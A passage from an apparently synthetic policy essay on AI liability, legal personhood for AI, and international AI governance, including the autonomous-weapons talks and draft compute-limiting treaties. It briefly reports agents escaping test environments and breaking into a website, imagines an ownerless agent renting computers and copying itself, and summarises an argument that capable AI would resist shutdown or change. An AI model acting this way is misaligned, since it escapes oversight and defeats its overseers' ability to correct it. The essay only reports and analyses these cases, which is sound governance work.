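The long supply chain also becomes less of a problem, because the patient can sue the maker of the finished system or, if a faulty component caused the harm, the maker of that component. A company that substantially modifies a system counts as its manufacturer. If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves. Developers remain responsible for defects that their updates introduce.

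The directive still leaves out a great deal:

- *Types of harm.* It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. An applicant who loses a job because an AI system discriminated against her can't claim under it. Nor can someone whose only loss is money.
- *Who can claim.* Only individuals can. Services Australia would have had no claim under such a law, even for the cost of its investigation.
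- *Timing.* If the hospital's developer put the system on the market in November 2026, the old rules apply, at least until someone substantially modifies it.
- *Undiscoverable defects.* In most member states a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. For models whose behaviour surprises their own makers, that defence could be generous.
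- *Bad advice.* The directive doesn't count information as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gives the same advice is software, but its developer will surely cite the horseradish case.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to fill some of these gaps. It would have covered fault-based claims, including some discrimination claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the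 proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The proposal could have covered claims that the product rules don't, such as the rejected job applicant's, although critics thought it duplicated those rules.

She may still have a claim under equality law, or under EU data protection law, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. But she has to find out largely on her own that an algorithm rejected her, and why.

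### Negligence, and defendants abroad

In countries without such a directive, and for harms it doesn't cover, victims mostly rely on negligence. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty to take care and fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused her damage. Negligence law is flexible enough to cover machines that legislators didn't foresee. It can also make the hospital liable, which the product directive mostly doesn't, for example if managers ignored warnings about the ranking or had too few nurses to check it.

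AI makes the standard of care hard to define. If most hospitals use the same ranking system, a hospital can say it acted as others did, and the developer can say it couldn't have foreseen the particular mistake. Public incident reports weaken the developer's defence over time. According to the review, incidents like the Medicare breach "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". After 2026, a developer will find it difficult to convince a judge that nobody could have foreseen an agent breaking into a website. Each public report therefore helps later victims, including those in other countries, which is another reason to publish them.

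Courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, because one mistake can cost thousands of people a little money each. AI systems make this kind of mistake. If a bank's model wrongly turns down 50,000 people for loans, few of them will have lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. A group action can help where the law allows one.

Victims face several more obstacles when the developer is in another country. A patient in Kenya who wants to sue a Californian developer must find a court that will hear her, persuade it to apply a law that helps her, and get documents from servers in another country. If she wins in Kenya and the developer has no property there, she has to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. The United States has signed the 2019 Hague convention on recognising foreign judgments but hasn't ratified it, so whether the court will enforce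 the judgment depends largely on state law.

She could sue in the United States instead, but a judge there may decide that the case belongs in her home country. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, victims sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. In 1986 the judge ruled that India was the more suitable place for the case. Three years later the company settled with the Indian government for 470 million dollars, which many survivors considered far too low. Unlike the Bhopal victims, who knew where the gas had come from, a victim of an AI agent might not even know which country it was running in.

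The European rules reduce this problem by giving victims somebody nearby to sue. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative inside the EU can be liable too, and the AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative. A small country could copy this rule, but a developer might decide not to sell there. This risk is a good reason for Leo to connect remedies with international institutions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires governments that join to provide remedies for certain harms, but a patient's chances of getting one still depend mainly on where she lives and where the developer keeps its assets.

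### Would legal personhood for AI leave victims with a "faceless entity"?

If it is so hard to find a responsible human, the law could make the AI system itself responsible. In a February 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament asked the Commission to study, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission never proposed such a law. In October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

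A Canadian case supports Leo XIV's warning in October that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after his trip. When he complained to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested, according to the tribunal's summary, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Accepting this would have left Moffatt with a claim against software that had no money to pay him. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

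Leo gives his deeper reasons in no. 99 of the encyclical, which he quoted to the researchers. He writes that AI systems don't have experiences or a body, don't go through joy and pain, don't mature through relationships, and don't know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. If he is right, punishing an AI system is pointless in one important sense, because it can't feel guilt or fear prison. Some philosophers would question whether this will hold for every future system, and Leo doesn't offer a way to test it.

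But no. 99 doesn't settle the question of legal personhood, because companies don't feel joy or pain either. Lawyers call them persons because they can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. This often helps victims, since suing Air Canada is easier than working out which of its employees set up the chatbot, and the airline has more money than any of them. Legal personhood can be a practical device, and lawmakers can grant as much or as little of it as they need.

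A company has directors with legal duties, an address, accounts and, usually, some assets. An AI system would have none of these unless the law required them. Owners normally don't have to pay a company's debts, and some put dangerous activities into a subsidiary with almost no money. *Of, for, and by the people* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) argues against AI personhood on similar grounds, warning that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. Leo's "faceless entity" already exists as the shell company, and a developer could run a risky agent through one without any new law on AI.

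Recent academic proposals for AI personhood mostly avoid the crude version. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as it finds useful. A society could then give courts an entity to sanction without first deciding whether AI is conscious. This is most attractive for an agent that nobody controls any longer, such as one that keeps earning money and renting computers after its owner has died. Its victims already face an entity with no person behind it, and legal status might at least let a court seize what the agent owns. Maritime law has long done something similar with ships. If the owner is out of reach, a creditor can have the ship arrested in port and sold. The comparison is limited because an AI agent, unlike a ship, could copy itself elsewhere overnight.

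Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) has a different aim, which is to protect humans. They argue that a highly capable AI with its own goals would have reason to resist humans who can switch it off or change it whenever they like, but that it would have something to gain from peaceful cooperation if it could own property, make contracts and sue. This argument doesn't depend on AI systems having the inner life that no. 99 denies them.

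Leo's objection defeats any legal status that makes an AI system liable instead of its developer or user, because the victim would lose a defendant who can pay and the developer would have less reason to be careful. The objection is much weaker if the developer and user stay fully liable and the system also has its own compulsory fund. The heart patient would then have one more source of money, and she could learn from a public register whose system ranked her. Leo might still worry, plausibly, that judges and journalists would slowly get used to blaming the machine, but lawmakers would have to weigh that risk against the benefit to the patient.

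The objection has little force against proposals to give AI agents legal duties without rights, such as a duty to obey computer-crime law, provided that a person or company answers for any breach. It is stronger against Salib and Goldstein's proposal. An AI system with its own property could pay damages, but its developer might then deny responsibility for the system's actions on the grounds that it was an independent owner. Rules against treating AI systems cruelly wouldn't need to make those systems legal persons or liable for harm. Animal-welfare laws already protect animals without doing either.

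Compulsory insurance would get victims paid without creating electronic persons. Most countries require drivers to insure their cars, so a pedestrian can usually recover her losses even if the driver can't pay. The 2017 resolution suggested similar insurance for robots and a compensation fund for damage that no policy covers, which wouldn't require electronic persons either. Before setting a price, an insurer would also want to know how a developer tests its agents. The price would be hard to set because there are few past claims to base it on and one faulty model can harm people in many countries on the same day.

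## The international bodies that exist and what they can require

Inspectors and victims both depend mainly on national or EU law. Several international bodies also deal with AI, but most can't require anything of a developer. Some were already at work when Leo said in October that the world needs effective international institutions.

Some of these bodies advise by collecting evidence or recommending principles. Others host talks where governments exchange views and may issue a declaration. A few create legal duties for the states that join them. Those duties usually bind only states, so the developer of the hospital's ranking system would not be affected until a government changed its national law.

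### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution covers only non-military AI.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the first 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

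These rules protect the panel from any one government or company, but the panel doesn't examine developers, so it isn't independent oversight in Leo's sense. It mainly summarises existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". If developers haven't published how often their agents escape from test environments, the panel can point out the gap but, unlike the EU AI Office, it can't demand the records.

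The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is an obvious comparison, because its reports have no legal force but strongly influence climate negotiations. However, climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without permission from oil companies, while scientists who want to study an unreleased AI model need its developer's consent.

The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and every UN member can attend. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit to which the Holy See sent its message, and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. Under the resolution, the panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, and the subjects for discussion include human rights, the compatibility of national rules, and "transparency, accountability and human oversight". Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from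 a developing country, then summarise the discussion, so governments could discuss accountability at the July session without taking on any new duty.

The Dialogue's main advantage is its membership. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Their absence matters to anyone who takes the word "global" in "global common good" seriously. A Pacific government that buys its AI from abroad can now at least raise its complaints in the Dialogue.

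The Assembly could outvote the United States in February because nothing it decided bound the United States. Governments accept majority voting much more readily when the result is a report or a meeting than when it is a law.

### The AI summits

The AI summits have even less structure, with no charter, no fixed membership and no power over anyone. Each host country chooses whom to invite, drafts a declaration and seeks endorsements.

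At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm. The countries included the United States and China. The participants also backed an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to endorse the declaration. More than 80 countries, including the United States and Britain, endorsed the February 2026 New Delhi declaration, but it was also voluntary.

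The summits came closest to a checkable standard in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company was to describe the level of risk it would find intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but each company chose its own threshold, so two developers could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks. A company that broke the promise would face no penalty.

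### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, began work on advanced AI at its 2023 summit in Hiroshima. That October, its leaders agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing models before release and reporting their limitations.

The OECD launched a questionnaire based on the code in February 2025. Developers describe how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD puts the answers online. The first answers, published that April, came from twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

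Because participating developers all answer the same questions, a hospital choosing between two of them can compare how they say they deal with faults. It would learn less from two sets of company principles. The hospital can't tell whether the answers are accurate, since the OECD doesn't test the models or audit the companies. A developer with something to hide can also answer vaguely or decline to take part.

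The framework therefore provides part of what Leo means by accountability, because a named company explains its conduct in public. But it gives nobody a way to challenge the explanation or claim compensation.

### China's proposed organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China suggested headquartering it there. He presented it as a way to coordinate countries' approaches to AI and stop the technology from becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies.

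Leo also worries about concentrated power and wants the benefits of AI to reach everyone, so he could agree with much of Li's proposal. But it contained no voting rule, no power to inspect developers and no procedure for victims. An organisation that trained engineers in poorer countries and shared models with them could do a lot of good without meeting any of Leo's three requirements. Being based in Shanghai might also make it awkward for the organisation to examine Chinese developers, just as an American institute has trouble seeming neutral about American ones.

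### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the European Union. It adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024, after negotiating it with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and the Holy See. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, and it comes closer to Leo's list than anything else in this group.

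The EU, Britain, the United States and seven others signed the convention when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. A state must ratify the convention as well as sign it to be bound by its rules. The convention comes into force after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It hadn't reached that number by the end of 2025.

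A party to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. It must also require risk assessments and set up or choose at least one body to oversee compliance. Article 26 requires that body to be independent and impartial and to have the powers, expertise and money it needs. The parties report to a joint conference, which can discuss problems and make recommendations. The conference has no inspectors of its own and can't fine anyone.

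Article 14 deals with remedies. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the authorities must ensure that people get enough information to contest decisions made with it and can complain to a competent body. This could be very useful to the heart patient whom the hospital's system ranked too low, because she can't contest her ranking until she learns that software produced it.

However, the same article requires remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and consistent with national law. A state that already owes its people a remedy for a human rights violation must make that remedy work when AI is involved, but the article doesn't require the state to provide remedies it doesn't already owe.

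The convention also has several exemptions:

- It doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security.
- It leaves out research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may either apply the convention's main obligations or address the risks by "other appropriate measures".

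The last of these matters a great deal to the patient, because the convention would cover her directly in a public hospital, but her protection in a private one would depend on which option her government chose. The research exemption resembles the one that may keep OpenAI and Anthropic from answering to the EU for their agents' escapes, although a test that lets an agent reach the open internet could well interfere with someone's rights.

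These weaknesses exist partly because the negotiators wanted many countries to join. They especially wanted the United States to sign, and American officials resisted full coverage of private companies. The United States has signed the treaty but hasn't ratified it.

### How the bodies compare with the Pope's three requirements

The table includes the OECD and UNESCO, whose principles governments have accepted but not made law. "Empty" means the body has nothing of its own that meets the requirement, even weakly.

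| Body | Main role | Shared standards | Independent oversight | Accountability and remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Advises | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| UN Global Dialogue | Hosts talks | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| AI summits | Host talks | Voluntary declarations and company promises | Empty | Empty |
| Hiroshima framework | Advises and publishes reports | Voluntary code of conduct | Empty | Companies explain themselves; no remedy |
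| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | Would coordinate | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Council of Europe convention | Binds states that ratify, once in force | Binding but general duties | National bodies that each state sets up | Complaints and remedies through national authorities |
| UNESCO | Advises | Non-binding principles | Empty | Recommends redress; provides none |
| OECD | Advises | Non-binding principles | Empty | Recommends that people can challenge results; provides no remedy |

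The oversight column has only one entry, the fewest of any column. That entry relies on national bodies, so none of these organisations can itself send an inspector to a developer. The table lists more standards, but most are too general for the hospital to test its ranking system against.

An empty cell isn't always a failure. Scientists who had to judge individual companies might get less candid information from them, and the UN panel can help other bodies write better standards without writing any itself. Still, having eight organisations doesn't mean the world has plenty of AI governance, because a company could cooperate with all of them and never have an outsider look at its models.

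### The Geneva talks and what the Holy See wanted

Governments can already negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, one military use of AI, through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention, agreed in 1980, has 128 states parties, including the Holy See. Its five protocols restrict or ban particular kinds of weapon. The 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them widely, and many governments now hope to do the same with autonomous weapons.

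Leo had this convention in mind on 30 October, when he encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps" toward a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Such weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, according to the UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, had made a similar appeal in August. They warned that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines autonomously targeting humans (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, 2026).

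States had been discussing these weapons under the convention for more than ten years. In 2016 the parties' Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts to work on them, according to the CCW's *Final report* (2025). By December 2021 the Holy See was disappointed at the group's "minimal progress" toward negotiations, as Zengarini (2021) reported in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*. In May 2025 the Holy See (2025) backed a binding ban by 2026, and in February 2026 its representative called for an immediate moratorium. He argued that when machines become the combatants, the burden of responsibility disappears and wars become easier to start, as Altieri (2026) reports in *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*.

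*Magnifica Humanitas* deals with AI in war in nos. 198 to 200. The Holy See turned this teaching into a working paper for the November conference. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See mainly wants states to stop developing and using autonomous weapons at once, while they negotiate a binding instrument that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

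The prohibition quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* would cover systems that target people and any whose use is likely to cause "accidental human casualties". It would be broad, but it wouldn't ban every autonomous weapon. A warship's system for shooting down incoming missiles would probably remain legal, but a drone that hunts for tanks in a town would not, because somebody is likely to be standing near the tank.

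The Holy See's moral argument is that applying two rules in the laws of war takes human virtues that no machine can exercise. The rule of distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and the rule of proportionality forbids attacks that cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage expected. Suppose a commander could destroy an ammunition store in a strike that would kill perhaps three civilians. Software may estimate the number of deaths better than she can, but on this view it can't judge whether the advantage is worth three lives, and it can't be held responsible for the answer.

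A more practical argument in the paper is that opposing armies' algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and set off "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". This risk should worry even generals who have no interest in virtue. It also threatens both sides of a war, and a shared risk is usually what makes an arms agreement possible.

The Pope named no new body in his October speech, but InfoVaticana reports that the diplomats' paper revives the Holy See's 2021 proposal for an international organisation to supervise the development of AI.

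### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In November the conference had to decide whether to start negotiating a ban. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, circulated a proposal to do so. It set aside fifteen negotiating days in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028 for states to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish the draft protocol in 2027.

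Support for controls on AI weapons looked broad. On 29 October, the day before Leo spoke, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold treats as evidence of that support. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than supporting an instrument, and the campaigners had a reason to count generously.

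Under the convention's consensus rule, however, a decision passes only if no state party objects, so a single state can block procedural decisions as well as substantive ones. The *CCW Report* (2025) from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows these meetings, describes how some states had already prevented debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. It also says it had been difficult to find a delegation willing to chair the 2026 conference. When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda.

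Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the draft through the rest of the week. He openly favours a treaty, and some of his account rests on what delegates told him about closed meetings, but the changes in wording are precise:

- By Thursday evening, the working parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed text. Someone had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol".
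- On Friday afternoon, states considered a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During the night, this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then one with binding and non-binding "elements" and no such presumption.
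- At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference adopted that last version on 21 November. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument. States will decide whether it should be binding only after the drafting is finished, and each will again have a veto.

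Russia appears to have done most of the blocking in the final hours. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to JURIST, and Løvold describes both countries as weakening the text. These accounts don't make clear whether the United States would have vetoed the original draft on its own, because Russia's opposition made a US veto unnecessary.

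### Whether the existing law is enough

Russia argued, with some justification, that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. A commander breaks the law today by sending a weapon that can't tell a soldier from a farmer into a village, whether it is a drone or an artillery shell. A new treaty could even do harm if it encouraged armies to think that anything it didn't mention was allowed.

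But the existing rules don't specify how much a person must know or do before a machine attacks. One army could require an officer to approve each target, while another could let her approve a list of 500 in the morning and then leave, and both would claim to exercise judgment. The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", and a protocol could make that phrase more specific by limiting, for instance, how long a weapon may search for targets or how large an area it may cover. Under Russia's argument, states would have principles but no shared standard, which is the gap Leo complained about in October.

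A new protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia and the United States could have allowed the negotiations and then refused to join. Presumably they feared that a treaty would put pressure on them anyway, by making their allies reluctant to buy or host the weapons it covered.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The step is small compared with the group's previous instructions. Since 2023 the experts had been asked only for "elements of an instrument", and now they must write the instrument. Midweek, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to act, and the ICRC afterwards regretted that they hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had helped bring the researchers to the Pope three weeks earlier, called the result "an empty agreement".

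The critics are closer to the truth if the conference is judged by Leo's own standard of concrete steps toward a ban. The conference removed the word "prohibitions" from its decision and set no moratorium, so armies can develop and use these weapons during the two years of drafting.

### Consensus, and rules for civilian AI

Consensus gives the most reluctant state control over the text, particularly when the other states would rather have a weak agreement than none. The majority in Geneva made repeated concessions to keep Russia and the United States from objecting, but neither country agreed to negotiate. Once the talks had passed their last scheduled day, Russia could wait instead of compromising.

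The consensus rule doesn't always have this effect. The same convention, whose members included Russia and the United States, banned blinding lasers when neither country thought it needed them. The General Assembly set up the UN's AI panel without a vote, although the United States later opposed its members. Consensus seems to work when powerful states have to give up little. Limits on autonomous weapons would now require them to give up more, because armies are already using AI to help choose targets.

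Governments that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW. Campaigners and willing states did this for landmines after the CCW had agreed only on restrictions, and they produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, decided to leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also fail to attract major powers and later lose members, although those that stayed would have a definite rule to follow.

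Countries may still be able to agree on rules for civilian AI despite their disagreement over weapons in Geneva. A country can refuse a weapons treaty and keep its weapons, but a company that refuses a market's safety rules may lose access to that market, so the EU can regulate American developers without American consent. Civilian developers also have reasons to want common standards, since building one version of a medical system is cheaper than building thirty. Inspectors can also test a hospital's ranking system without learning military secrets.

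Frontier AI is harder to classify as civilian or military. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can also find them in an enemy's radar. A government that values this ability may not want foreign inspectors near the model, even if a private company built it for ordinary customers. Both the UN resolution and the Council of Europe's convention exclude military uses, which made them easier to agree on, but a frontier model's civilian and military versions may be the same set of weights.

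## Proposals for a stronger international AI institution, and the objections

No international body that deals with AI can yet send an inspector to a developer. In September 2026, a few weeks before Leo spoke to the researchers, twenty countries including Germany and Canada called for a global body to oversee AI (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). The United States did not join them. The AI company Anthropic had proposed something similar. Researchers have been designing such bodies since at least 2023, and they disagree about what a body should inspect and what should happen to a country that refuses.

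### Two designs from 2023

The main ideas go back to two papers from the summer of 2023. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, began by listing eight things an international body could do. Four concern research and access: studying AI safety, building agreement about risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and getting it to people who lack it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper then sorts these functions into four possible institutions:

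- A *Commission on Frontier AI* would assess the evidence, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.
- An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check that they do.
- A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would buy or build AI for countries that the market serves badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines.
- An *AI Safety Project* would give leading researchers computing power and access to models, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.

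Only the Governance Organization would provide what Leo calls shared standards and independent oversight. The Collaborative fits his demand that the benefits of AI reach everyone fairly. None of the eight functions includes hearing complaints or compensating people, so the heart patient whom the hospital's system ranked too low would get nothing directly from any of these institutions.

Governments have since created rough equivalents of the easier parts. The UN's scientific panel resembles the Commission, and the national testing institutes do some of the Safety Project's work. They have not created the Governance Organization, which would require powerful states and companies to give up the most.

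*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual companies to national regulators. Its auditors would check whether a country's own rules and regulator meet international standards.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) already does this for air safety. In 2015 it found serious gaps in how Thailand supervised its airlines. ICAO didn't have to ground any aircraft, because Japan and South Korea penalized Thai airlines by stopping them from adding flights. Thailand spent about two years repairing its system before ICAO cleared it.

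For AI, the penalties would be bans on importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries and on selling those countries inputs such as specialised chips. Certification could require members to enforce both bans, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the organisation, and that the trade rules could then give the rest a reason to join.

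The founders would first need a standard to certify against. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions regulate nearly the same subjects in similar terms but differ in almost everything else, including which models their laws cover. The EU and South Korea identify models by a measurable property, while Singapore goes by the kind of content a model produces. An auditor would have to decide whether such different laws are equally strict.

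### A state that lets a developer refuse inspection

Suppose a medium-sized country, Norland, is a certified member. Its law allows a national regulator to inspect frontier developers. Norland's largest developer, which earns $2 billion a year, refuses to show inspectors its newest model. The government is proud of the company and tells the regulator to drop the matter.

On their next visit, the international auditors ask the regulator for its inspection records, which they can do without entering the developer's building. They find none for the country's most important developer and conclude that Norland doesn't enforce its own law. Under the proposal, failure to enforce is as good a reason to refuse a certificate as a weak law. Norland presumably gets a warning and a deadline, and then loses its certificate.

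The developer first loses market access, so hospitals in certified countries can no longer buy the patient-ranking system built on its model. But the ban applies to all of Norland, so the country's makers of cars and medical scanners also lose customers if their products contain Norland's AI. If those exports are worth 40 billion dollars a year, the government is risking them to protect a company that earns 2 billion, and the carmakers will point this out. A fine on the developer alone would never create that pressure. The ban is also rather unfair to the carmakers, since they let every inspector in.

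The chip embargo works more slowly. Certified countries stop selling advanced chips to Norland, but the developer keeps those it has, so it can still run its current model and probably finish training the next one. The embargo starts to hurt the developer when its rivals have newer chips and its own begin to fail. Until then, it might rent computing power abroad, unless the export rules cover rental.

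Norland would probably give in. If the United States were in Norland's position, the other members would have to remove American AI from their hospitals, offices and phones, and many of the chips they'd be withholding are American designs. They have some leverage, because American chip designers depend on factories and machines abroad. But the United States could retaliate in trade or defence, and most members would find a reason to renew its certificate. China would also be hard to punish, because it has a huge home market and makes some of its own chips. The penalty is therefore weakest against the two countries where most frontier AI development happens.

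The Financial Action Task Force, a similar organisation that sets standards against money laundering, has had this trouble. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine also repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia. By the end of 2025 it hadn't done so, though it had long blacklisted Iran and North Korea.

The proposal has two smaller gaps. A customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model wrote part of a car's software. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so Norland could commission the disputed model for its intelligence service and tell the auditors it was outside their remit.

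### Draft treaties that would limit frontier AI

By 2025 some researchers wanted much more than inspection and were drafting agreements to limit what anyone may build. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned about dangerous AI for many years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that nobody be allowed to build superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades.

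The draft limits how many arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. Companies had already passed the proposed limit: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The ban would apply only to new training, so people could keep using existing models.

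To enforce the limit, the parties would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and could admit other powerful states to it. A country that broke the rules, or stayed out and tried to build superintelligence, would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then "other means" of disrupting its work, which could presumably include sabotage or force.

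The draft treaty's most controversial part is its ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² operations what takes 10²⁴ today, and the whole range that the treaty monitors would be as dangerous as the range it bans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that if governments controlled only computing power, AI would keep improving through data and algorithms. The draft therefore forbids research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations easier to hide. Since perhaps only tens of thousands of people can do such research, the drafters think that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could detect violations. They say they aren't excited about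 restricting research, and many scientists would object more strongly.

Whether the treaty seems reasonable depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The draft argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million will think the treaty gives up decades of medical and scientific progress for very little.

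Even people who want a treaty disagree about how much computing to allow for training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, four of which set a strict ceiling on training. One chose 10²⁴ operations, one 10²⁵ and two 10²⁷, so the loosest ceilings allow a thousand times as much computing as the strictest. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much computing is dangerous, and that governments don't yet have the will to adopt their proposed agreement. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

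### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that numerous scholars and practitioners have proposed an institution for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA has existed since 1957. Its inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons, and the process has five steps:

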